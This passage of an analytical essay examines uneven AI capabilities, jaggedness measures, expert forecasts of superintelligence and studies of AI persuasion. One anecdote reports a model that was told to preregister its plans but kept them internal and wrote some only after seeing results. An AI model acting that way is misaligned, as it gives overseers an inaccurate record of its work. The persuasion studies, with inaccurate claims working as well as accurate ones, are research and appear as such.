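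The premise about people is fairly well supported, because their scores on different mental tests nearly always correlate positively. The correlations are only moderate, so a brilliant mathematician can still write badly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are sceptical of the premise, and cite the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that human abilities are separate and only weakly related.

Moderate correlations also weaken the conclusion, even if AI shares the human pattern exactly. If scores on two axes follow bell curves and have a correlation of *r*, someone who is *z* standard deviations above average on axis A can be expected to be this far above average on axis B:

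$$\mathbb{E}[z_B \mid z_A] = r\, z_A$$

If ability in mathematics and ability in, say, history have a correlation of 0.5, we would expect an AI four standard deviations above the human average in mathematics to be two above it in history. That would put it in about the top 2% of people, which is excellent but well short of superhuman. The argument's premises therefore don't establish its conclusion, even if all of them are granted.

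### Strange intelligence

The premise that AI shares the human pattern is the weakest of the three. Human abilities probably correlate because people have similar brains, and because health and schooling affect many abilities at once. A language model has a different architecture and learned differently, so there is little reason to assume that its abilities correlate in the same way.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel use "strange intelligence" to describe a combination of superhuman ability in some domains and subhuman performance in others, in contrast to the "familiar intelligence" of people. A strange intelligence can also be uneven within a domain, producing a brilliant insight along with an error few humans would make. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems", which exceed people at some things and fall far below them at others without ever passing through a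 roughly human stage.

Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that anyone would conclude from this that human-level AGI has arrived. They argue that solving the puzzles on an IQ test at best correlates with some wider ability in one species, humans.

An AI's bizarre mistake is weak evidence about its other abilities, just as a single triumph is. For example, researchers can alter a photo so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, gets it wrong. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that classifiers making these errors were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. The errors therefore don't prove that a classifier has no understanding of what it labels, as critics have claimed. People also fall for optical illusions, and nobody thinks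 this disproves human intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also reject ranking intelligences on a single scale. If one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, they point out, an equally plausible formula with different weights would give a very different number. This is a serious problem for AGI, because a system that is ahead of people on half the axes and behind on the rest could rank above or below "human level" depending on the weights. The problem is much less serious for general superintelligence. If an AI is far ahead on nearly every axis, almost any sensible weighting will put it ahead overall.

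They also predict that general superintelligence is unlikely, because people will probably keep some advantages for as long as their architecture differs from AI's. A different architecture is a reason to expect uneven abilities, but it doesn't by itself imply that people will keep an advantage, since an AI's weakest ability could still be above the human level.

### An index of jaggedness

Strange intelligence would be a more useful idea if someone could measure it. Morris and colleagues, in their paper on jaggedness, propose an index that does roughly this. They first calculate a model's *z*-score on each task *i* and cut off anything beyond a limit *C*, such as 3:

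$$z'_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

The cut-off stops one enormous score from dominating the result. The jaggedness index *J* is then the standard deviation of these values over all *N* tasks:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i - \bar{z}'\right)^2}$$

If a model is equally far above or below people on every task, *J* is zero. The maximum is *C*.

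Their worked example uses AIME 2025, a 15-question exam for strong high-school mathematicians, and ARC-AGI-1, an earlier version of the coloured-grid puzzles.

| | AIME 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 64.2% | |
| Human standard deviation | 3.5 | 22.8 points | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 (*z* = 1.99) | 41% (*z* = −1.02) | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 (*z* = 2.29) | 75% (*z* = 0.47) | 0.91 |

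With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two values. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that is

$$J = \frac{1.99 - (-1.02)}{2} \approx 1.50$$

Gemini 2.5 Pro was therefore in about the top 3% of the human comparison group at mathematics and the bottom 16% at the puzzles. If the two abilities had a correlation of 0.5 in people, only about one person in 100 with that mathematics score would do so badly at the puzzles. Someone who saw only the exam result and assumed the human pattern would have greatly overestimated the model's performance on the puzzles.

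The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, looks much more ordinary. Under the same assumption, about 22% of people with its mathematics score would do as badly or worse on the puzzles. The index fell by 0.6 in one generation because the model improved far more on its weak axis than on its strong one, so a real weakness in an AI's profile can disappear quickly.

Morris and colleagues offer these figures only to illustrate the method, and two tests are far too few to describe a model. More tests wouldn't necessarily fix other problems, such as the difference between the human comparison groups. People who take AIME are already good at mathematics. Compared with ordinary adults, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably have reached the limit of 3 on that test, which would raise the index to about 2.

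Test ceilings, by contrast, lower the index. A perfect AIME score is only 2.50 standard deviations above the human average, and a perfect ARC-AGI-1 score is 1.57 above. Any model with full marks on both will have a *J* of 0.47, even if it is barely good enough for one test and far better than the other requires. Some of the fall from 1.50 to 0.91 may therefore be due to mathematics scores having little room left to rise.

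The index also can't show whether a system is superhuman. A model with *z*-scores of 3 and 1 has a *J* of 1, and so does a model with scores of 1 and −1, but the first is ahead of the average person on both axes and the second on only one. Morris and colleagues recommend publishing the full profile alongside the index, which solves this problem.

### The correlation across models

A good counterargument is that AI abilities are correlated, so a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Researchers often check this with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that explain many test scores, and they generally find that a small number of factors accounts for most of the differences between models. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this correlation to put dozens of benchmarks on one scale, which would make little sense if the results were unrelated.

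thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5.2 is substantially better than earlier Claude models at controlling physical robots, including on tasks it was never explicitly trained on. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots. If general progress can carry over from text to robot control, the boundaries between axes may matter less than Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest.

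This is real evidence of shared ability, but it concerns how models compare with each other. A superhuman claim concerns how they compare with people. The following invented scores show the difference:

| | Mathematics | Repairing a bicycle from video instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 60 | 20 |
| Model 3 | 80 | 30 |
| Model 4 | 100 | 40 |
| Typical adult | 50 | 50 |

Each of the four models has a repair score equal to half its mathematics score minus 10, so the correlation between the two axes is exactly 1. Yet all four models are worse than a typical adult at repairs, and the one with a perfect mathematics score is ten points behind.

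This is possible because a correlation doesn't change if every score on one axis goes down by the same amount:

$$\operatorname{corr}(A,\, B - c) = \operatorname{corr}(A,\, B)$$

Subtracting 100 points from every model's repair score would leave the correlation at 1 and make all of them hopeless at repairs.

Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a similar result with an AI judge built to mark the Remote Labor Index, a test of AI on real freelance projects. Researchers adjusted the judge so that its average verdict on four earlier models matched that of human judges. It then ranked the full set of models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But it passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, almost three times the 6.25% that people passed.

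Models can also share a weakness. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) profiled six AI systems on eight mental abilities, using about 19,500 test questions that they had graded for how much of each ability was needed. The systems' results varied more across abilities than across model families. The invented table has roughly this pattern, with columns that differ in the same way for all the models. Prunty and colleagues haven't yet checked their scale against human results, so their profiles can't show which weaknesses are below human level.

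Given the correlation, a new model that sets a record in mathematics is probably better than its predecessors at many other things too. Someone who has measured earlier models on both axes can also estimate the new model's score on the second. In the invented table, a fifth model with a mathematics score of 90 should score about 35 at repairs. Making this estimate requires the earlier models' repair scores, and comparing the new model with people at repairs also requires a human score, so the mathematics result alone is not enough for either.

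Estimating a model's score on one test from its scores on others can fail, because much of the correlation between tests probably comes from progress over time. A model from 2026 beats one from 2023 at nearly everything, so a table that includes both will show strong correlations. Rankings among the latest models are less consistent across tests. Fable 5.2 scored 173.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, ahead of every other model that thezvi lists, but on ProgramBench, a programming test, it scored 85.6% while the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2%. Fable 5.2 also did worse than the best earlier Claude model on PhysicianBench, a medical test, though Anthropic attributed that difference to noise.

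Skill at AI research might be a special case, because a system that has it could help build others with wider abilities. But the first system could do this without having those abilities itself.

### How uneven current systems are

In their early 2026 safety report, Bengio and colleagues described AI capabilities as jagged. Leading systems could solve very hard problems but struggled with some apparently simpler ones, such as counting the objects in a picture. Models have improved a great deal since then and no longer fail at some of the old examples. Fable 5.2 scores 79% on the ARC-AGI-3 games with the test's standard software and 97.7% with Anthropic's own.

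The Remote Labor Index is probably the best single source on how much the unevenness of AI capabilities still matters for work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, including architecture, animation, data analysis and game development. In total, the projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth over $140,000. Human judges compare the AI's work on each project with what a paid professional delivered. The main measure, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the judges consider the AI's work at least as good.

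| Date | Best system | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | about 99 |

Scale Labs, which created the index with the Center for AI Safety, published the 2.5% figure at its launch. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the latest figure, about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The rise reflects better test conditions as well as better models. By the time of the Fable 5 result, the evaluators were giving each system up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticised the work until it approved it or the money ran out.

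The number of projects on which AI did at least as well as the professional rose from 6 to about 99 in 13 months. On the other 141 or so, the best available AI still did worse, even though AI was at the same time proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This is strong evidence against the idea that superhuman ability in mathematics brings all other abilities up with it.

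A system could be as good as the professionals without an automation rate of 100%, because a second professional would not match the first on every project either. If judges always had to pick a winner between two equally skilled people, each would win half the time. A rate somewhat above 50% could therefore mean that a system is about as good as the professionals, depending on how often the judges call a tie. At 41.3%, Fable 5.2 may be closer to an ordinary freelancer than it appears, although it could still fail nearly every project of some kinds.

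In software, AI tends to fail more often on tasks that take people longer. On the Remote Labor Index, however, success didn't fall as human working time rose, at least for models up to Fable 5. Models finished in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would have taken a person hours, yet they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can sometimes do quickly. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and had no textures.

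A client needs both the picture and the model, so the weaker ability can spoil the whole project. Prunty and colleagues have a formula for this kind of problem. If a job needs several abilities with levels θ and weights *w*, the system's suitability is

$$S = \left(\sum_k w_k\, \theta_k^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. Take a system with a level of 9 on one ability and 1 on another, both equally important. If strengths fully compensate (*p* = 1), its suitability is 5. With the researchers' default (*p* close to 0), it is 3. If the weakest ability decides everything, it is 1. Raising the strong ability from 9 to 16 wouldn't help at all in the last case. When Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees in six fields what their work required, the answers converged on a shared core of abilities. A weakness in one of those could hold a system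 back in many jobs at once.

In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He considers Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by that standard, and thinks its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

In one test, Mollick had the model do original research. The model found that when Colorado cut the fee for registering a company from $50 to $1, registrations rose by about 17%, without a comparable rise in later business activity. On a first reading, Mollick judged the paper better than he would expect from a second-year PhD student. But the paper was 182 pages long, because the model had answered every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything. He had also told it to preregister its plans,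 which means publishing them before seeing the results, but it kept them inside the project and wrote some after earlier results were in.

He also asked it to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun. He found no major errors in the result, but the first version was a joyless 15-week website with tests, and the next was a children's game that involved ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but did not identify any of them on its own.

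These are one user's impressions, and Mollick admits that he sometimes can't tell whether the AI lacked taste or he had failed to explain what he wanted. They are still useful, because few benchmarks would detect such weaknesses. The joyless version of the Auden website would have received full marks on a test that checked its facts. If AI's remaining weaknesses are mostly in taste and judgement, benchmark scores may make its abilities look more even than they are.

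### Whether humans are general

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) argues that it is a mistake to treat humans as the standard for general intelligence, because humans aren't general themselves. On its account, evolution made people good at a narrow range of tasks that helped them survive, such as walking and recognising objects, and people seem general to themselves only because they don't notice what they can't do. By this reasoning, even Magnus Carlsen is bad at chess, because although he is much better than other people, it isn't hard to write a program that easily beats him.

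In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said an earlier version of the argument confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means doing well in every computable environment. In his view, brains are extremely general because they could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that real people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

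Goldfeder and colleagues seem right on this point. An ordinary laptop with unlimited memory could also compute anything computable, so meeting Hassabis's standard doesn't show that people are special. But he is right that "general" doesn't have to mean "universal". A person can learn to cook, drive, speak Portuguese and do accounts, and no chess engine can do any of these. That difference in breadth is important, even if people and chess engines can each do only a negligible share of all possible tasks.

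The dispute also matters less for superintelligence than for AGI. Bostrom's definition refers to domains "of interest", and Genewein and colleagues refer to human activity. Neither assumes that people are good at every computable task. If human abilities are a small and peculiar set, a system that far exceeds people across that set meets both definitions, whatever else it can't do.

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as the field's goal with *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI). An SAI could adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would judge it by how quickly it learns. An SAI might start out knowing nothing about tax law, as long as it could soon learn enough to outperform accountants.

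Goldfeder and colleagues expect such systems to specialise, and suggest that one AI should fold proteins and another should fold laundry. They rely partly on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which states, roughly, that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. But that average gives every problem equal weight, including countless problems with no pattern to learn. Real tasks share a lot of structure, so one method can be better at nearly all the tasks people care about. The RoboDojo result is also evidence against their view, since a general model beat most, but not all, of the specialists. They could fairly reply that large models may specialise internally.

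A superhuman score on one axis is even weaker evidence of SAI than of general superintelligence, because it shows what a system can do now but not how fast it could learn something else. AlphaZero is better evidence, since the same method learned chess, shogi and Go. But these are all board games with fixed rules and clear outcomes, and learning to run a hospital ward could be very different.

Goldfeder and colleagues object that testing performance leads to an endless list of benchmarks, and they see learning speed as a clearer measure. But learning speed also varies by task, so somebody still has to decide how much each task should count. For example, one system might learn a new board game in an hour but need a year to learn plumbing, while another needs a month for each.

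## How to write forecasts about superhuman performance on one axis

Whether an AI counts as superhuman depends on the tasks and people in the comparison, and so do forecasts of when AI will become superhuman. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' forecasts differed by 69 years between two questions that sound almost alike.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some forecast "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group forecast "full automation of labor", defined as the point when people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The instructions for both questions were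 to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

The dates come from pooled forecasts. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so 2047 is the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

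The order is backwards because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 results, which gave a 50% chance of automating all occupations within 122 years.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. The question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but the question about occupations didn't. The question about occupations also followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have been thinking about adoption, despite the instructions.

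Even the format of the answer changed the forecasts. Half the participants gave the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave the chance that it would be reached within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For machines that can do every task, the 50% date was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second.

Better wording wouldn't have fixed every forecast in the survey. Researchers in the same survey gave AI even odds of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, by about 2050. OpenAI's agents solved one in 2026. That question was fairly clear, and the researchers seem to have badly underestimated progress.

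A 2019 survey used a more exact definition, which *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reproduces. Machines would have to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do each task in 2019. The survey counted the tasks in the O\*NET database as economically relevant. This definition specifies the comparison group, its date and the list of tasks, but not who would test the machines or how.

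### Disagreeing about definitions and disagreeing about progress

Two prominent forecasts from 2026 also seem to be decades apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at prediction. The other forecast is the November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. It covers two milestones, a "superhuman AI researcher" (SAR) and a "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI).

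| Milestone | What the AI has to do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, while on sale and at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 2050 (median expert) or 2047 (median superforecaster), if it happens before 2100 |
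| SAR (AI Futures Project) | Be good enough at AI research that a company would choose it over the world's best human researchers working without AI | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| TED-AI (AI Futures Project) | Outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028, on the same assumption |

The first forecast is later than it looks. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and 2050 is the median date only if it does. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about

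$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

The experts' conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, so the overall chance passes 50% around 2057. The 2057 estimate is rough because it combines medians from different answers.

Some of the gap between the two groups comes from their definitions. Let *D* with a subscript for the forecaster be the date that person gives for a question *q*. If A answers question 1 and B answers question 2, the gap splits into two parts:

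$$D_A(q_1) - D_B(q_2) = \underbrace{D_A(q_1) - D_A(q_2)}_{\text{definitions}} + \underbrace{D_A(q_2) - D_B(q_2)}_{\text{progress}}$$

To measure each part of the gap, A would have to answer both questions. The Institute's post gives no forecast for TED-AI, so dividing the gap here is a matter of judgement. TED-AI has the harder standard, because it is compared with top experts. But AGI has to be on sale at a limited price, and a majority of the Institute's panel has to agree that it exists, whereas a company could build a TED-AI and keep it secret. Those conditions might add a few years, but it is hard to see how they could add twenty, so most of the gap is probably disagreement about progress.

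Timing may explain part of that disagreement. The November forecast relied heavily on a new report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. The Institute's experts also underestimated progress on at least one measure. They expected METR's 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but a model had already reached 3.1 hours by May 8.

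People who accept the same definition can disagree about a forecast without confusion over terms. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi uses the AI Futures Project's SAR milestone but puts the chance of reaching it in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He and Lifland disagree about progress, so a better definition wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

### Milestones chosen for their consequences

The SAR milestone covers only one kind of work, but forecasters chose it because of the effects such a system might have. Nick Bostrom used a similar approach in *Superintelligence* (2014) when he listed six "cognitive superpowers": improving one's own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. Chess isn't on the list because a system can't do much in the world by playing it well. Bostrom suspected that building a machine with any one superpower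 would be as hard as building general AI, but he could imagine a specialised engineering system that had the technology superpower and no other skills.

The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) uses more exact milestones. It defines a "superhuman coder" as an AI that a company could run with 5% of its computing budget in 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, with each copy completing the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. A company with 500 researchers would therefore have 15,000 copies, which together could do as much coding as 450,000 people as fast as its best coder.

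The copies' advantage is in speed and numbers, and they don't have to write better code than the best human. A system that wrote brilliant code slowly and at great expense would not qualify. This is sensible for a milestone meant to predict how much AI research would speed up, but someone who heard only the name would probably imagine something different.

A milestone can also keep its name after its definition changes. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland's superhuman AI researcher (SAR) had to meet the same 30-fold conditions. By December, the group had dropped those conditions in *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025). The new SAR only has to match the research judgement of a team whose members are all as good as the company's best researcher, and be able to automate its coding. SAR forecasts from April 2025 are therefore for a harder milestone than those from November 2026.

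### From AI research to general superintelligence

The argument for focusing on AI research is that a system that excels at it could build a better system, which could then build an even better one. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long each step would take if only humans did the research, and how much AI would speed it up. Their "superintelligent AI researcher" is vastly better than any human at AI research, and their artificial superintelligence (ASI) is vastly better at every cognitive task.

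| Step | Humans alone | Speed-up at the start and end | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | about 4 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | about 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | about 5 months |

If the speed-up were constant, a step that takes humans *H* years would take *H*/*m* years with a speed-up of *m*. The conclusion therefore depends on *m* becoming very large. If something held it at 10, the last two steps would take more than 11 years:

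$$\frac{19 + 95}{10} = 11.4$$

The human-only figures are also guesses. For the last step, Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2.4 years to a million.

Several bottlenecks could keep *m* low. Researchers have to wait for experiments to run, and faster coding doesn't shorten the wait. If coding takes up a share *f* of the research process and AI makes it *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by

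$$\frac{1}{1 - f + f/s}$$

If coding takes up half of research time (*f* = 1/2), coding 100 times faster would make research only about twice as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept this point but still guess that research would be five times as fast, partly because a company with much faster coding could organise its projects differently.

Ideas also get harder to find. Suppose AI doubles the pace of research after a time *T*, and each later doubling takes *b* times as long as the one before. Ten doublings take about 3.2*T* if *b* is 0.7, but about 26*T* if *b* is 1.2. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, *b* was 1.2 in the median case when only the AI's research judgement improved, and below 1 in 38% of simulations. More computing power would make progress faster than these figures imply.

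Progress on other axes may need other inputs. A program can test its own code in seconds, but a system learning to treat patients may have to wait months to find out whether a treatment worked. A superhuman AI researcher might find ways to learn from much less data, but that would be a further achievement.

By November 2026 there was evidence of a feedback loop. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would historically have been, far more than their model had predicted. That is well below 25 times, and it doesn't show how later bottlenecks will affect progress.

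In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave roughly even odds that the feedback argument was broadly correct, meaning that once AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. But the median chance given for AI becoming vastly better than humans was only 10% within two years of machines being able to do every task, and 60% within 30 years.

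All of this is a causal forecast. Even if it is right, a superhuman AI researcher is not itself a general superintelligence, just as a shipyard is not a ship. Ignoring other routes to superintelligence, the forecast has two factors:

$$P(\text{ASI by 2030}) = P(\text{SAR by 2030}) \times P(\text{ASI by 2030} \mid \text{SAR by 2030})$$

Someone who gives the first factor 70% and the second 40% should give superintelligence a probability of 28%. If a superhuman AI researcher arrived tomorrow, the first factor would become 100%, but the second would still be uncertain. Zvi blurs this distinction when he writes of superintelligence "that can fully automate AI R&D (SAR)", although he also describes SAR as a narrow capability that would quickly lead to broader ones.

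An AI could also change the world while it was still worse than most people at some things. AI research doesn't require transcribing music or calming an angry client, so a company could automate its research long before its system was good at either. A forecaster who tracks only performance on "virtually all tasks" might record nothing until after the most important events. The argument is weaker when the job requires the missing ability. For example, an AI that designs excellent experiments but can't tell when its results are wrong would still need people to check them.

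### Altman's forecast about persuasion

On October 25, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that he expected AI "to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post. Altman didn't say who the AI would have to out-persuade, about what, or by what date.

The early evidence was mixed. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Salvi and colleagues in which 900 people debated either GPT-4 or a human. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, its odds of persuading that person were 81.2% higher than those of a human without such information. If the human had a 50% chance of persuading someone, GPT-4 would have about a 64% chance. But *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*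 (2025) pooled studies comparing AI with human persuaders and found almost no average difference (0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09). Results varied a lot between studies, so one side may have been clearly ahead in some cases.

The AI kept its advantage even when the humans were paid to persuade. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a ten-question quiz while chatting with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the persuader had to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one.

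| Persuader's aim | Followed Claude | Followed a human |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Overall | 67.5% | 59.9% |

Claude's persuasiveness declined during the quiz, while the humans' did not. The human persuaders were also ordinary online participants, so the result supports the claim "better than paid amateurs".

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger study, with 76,977 people and 19 language models. It mainly compared models with each other and tested different ways of training and prompting them. Extra training could make a model up to 51% more persuasive, but we can't tell from that figure whether any model was more persuasive than a human.

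*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test so far. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a neutral chat about something else.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
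|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After losing, 43 of them spent about eight more hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their persuasiveness rose by one point, which could easily be chance.

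The highest estimated effect for any individual human was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. The individual estimates are imprecise because each person had few conversations. The average ranged from about 8 for the randomly chosen members of the public to 25 for the coached debaters. Even so, it seems unlikely that any of these people was more persuasive than the AI.

The AI was ahead when it could write much longer replies than the debaters and respond much faster. It averaged 294 words per reply and started replying in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two). The restriction also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Inaccurate claims were about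 as persuasive as accurate ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the AI could get people to act, since a change in attitude doesn't always change behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) had found sizeable effects on political behaviour but had not compared AI with professional persuaders. In the new experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

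Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI was still ahead by 1.5 points, but the difference in donations had disappeared.

The first half of Altman's forecast is therefore true under some definitions:

| Meaning of "superhuman persuasion" | Shown by late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Better than typical adults at changing political attitudes by text | Yes |
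| Better than elite debaters and professional canvassers at the same task | Yes |
| Better than coached debaters at the same length and speed | No, a tie |
| Better than professional canvassers at raising small donations by text | Yes |
| A larger effect on attitudes months later | Yes, by 1.5 points |
| Better than experts face to face, or than people's friends and doctors | Not tested in these experiments |

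The second row seems closest to what most people would mean, though Altman may have meant something more dramatic. A system that leads experts by four to six points is still far from being able to talk any person into anything.

The second half of the forecast looks right about the order, because AI was not superhuman at general intelligence when these experiments ended in May 2026. We can't yet say whether persuasion came "well before" it. The lead will be less than two years if TED-AI arrives in 2027, and more than twenty if the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are right.

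### "AI will be superhuman at medicine by 2028"

Altman's forecast would have been easier to judge if he had specified the five parts of a complete claim. "AI will be superhuman at medicine by 2028" is hard to judge for the same reason. Under one reading, it came true in 2025, when MAI-DxO beat generalists working from memory on difficult teaching cases. If medicine includes surgery, the forecast would require a robot that operates better than any surgeon. The date is also unclear, since "by 2028" could mean before the year begins or before it ends.

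A version that two strangers could settle in the same way has to choose one axis. Diagnosis at a first visit is a reasonable choice, because many patients need it and later events often show who was right:

> In the largest study that meets the conditions below, did the AI diagnose a larger share of patients correctly than the doctors did, by at least five percentage points and with a 95% confidence interval for the difference entirely above zero? The researchers must publish their plan before seeing the first patient, finish seeing patients by December 31, 2028, and publish full results by December 31, 2029. The AI must be one fixed version of a system that works without human help and costs at most $100 per patient to run. The patients must be at least 1,000 consecutive adults who come to general practices or emergency departments in at least two countries with a new complaint. At least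 50 fully qualified doctors who normally do this work must take part, and they can use reference books, search engines and colleagues, but no language models. Each patient must talk separately to the AI and a doctor, in random order. A nurse must give both the same examination findings and test results, and each must give one main diagnosis. Six months later, three specialists who don't know which side gave which diagnosis must decide by majority whether each was correct. If no study meets these conditions, the question is void.

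The capability only has to be "shown under test", so the system doesn't need regulatory approval or customers. The extra year for publication keeps journal delays from changing the answer. If exactly one side is right for about a quarter of the 1,000 patients, the margin of error on the lead is about three percentage points, so a five-point lead would be convincing.

The last line voids the question if nobody runs the study. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that anyone will run one and an 80% chance that the AI will win if they do. If a missing study counted as "no", the forecast would be 24%, and readers would mistake it for doubt about the AI. With the voiding rule, the forecaster can answer 80%. Researchers may be more likely to run a study they expect the AI to win, so 80% could still be a little high as a forecast of the capability itself.

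A draft like this needs testing. Its writer could invent ten study results and see whether two people who have never discussed the question reach the same verdicts on them. One study might report a lead of 4.96 points, which some people would round to five. In another, a nurse might have rephrased the AI's questions for a confused patient. If the two people disagree, the writer should change the wording before anyone makes a forecast. Defining the milestone only once also helps. The Forecasting Research Institute's post uses the 90th percentile in its main text, but a footnote describes the milestone as AI outperforming "the top human performance", which is a much higher bar.

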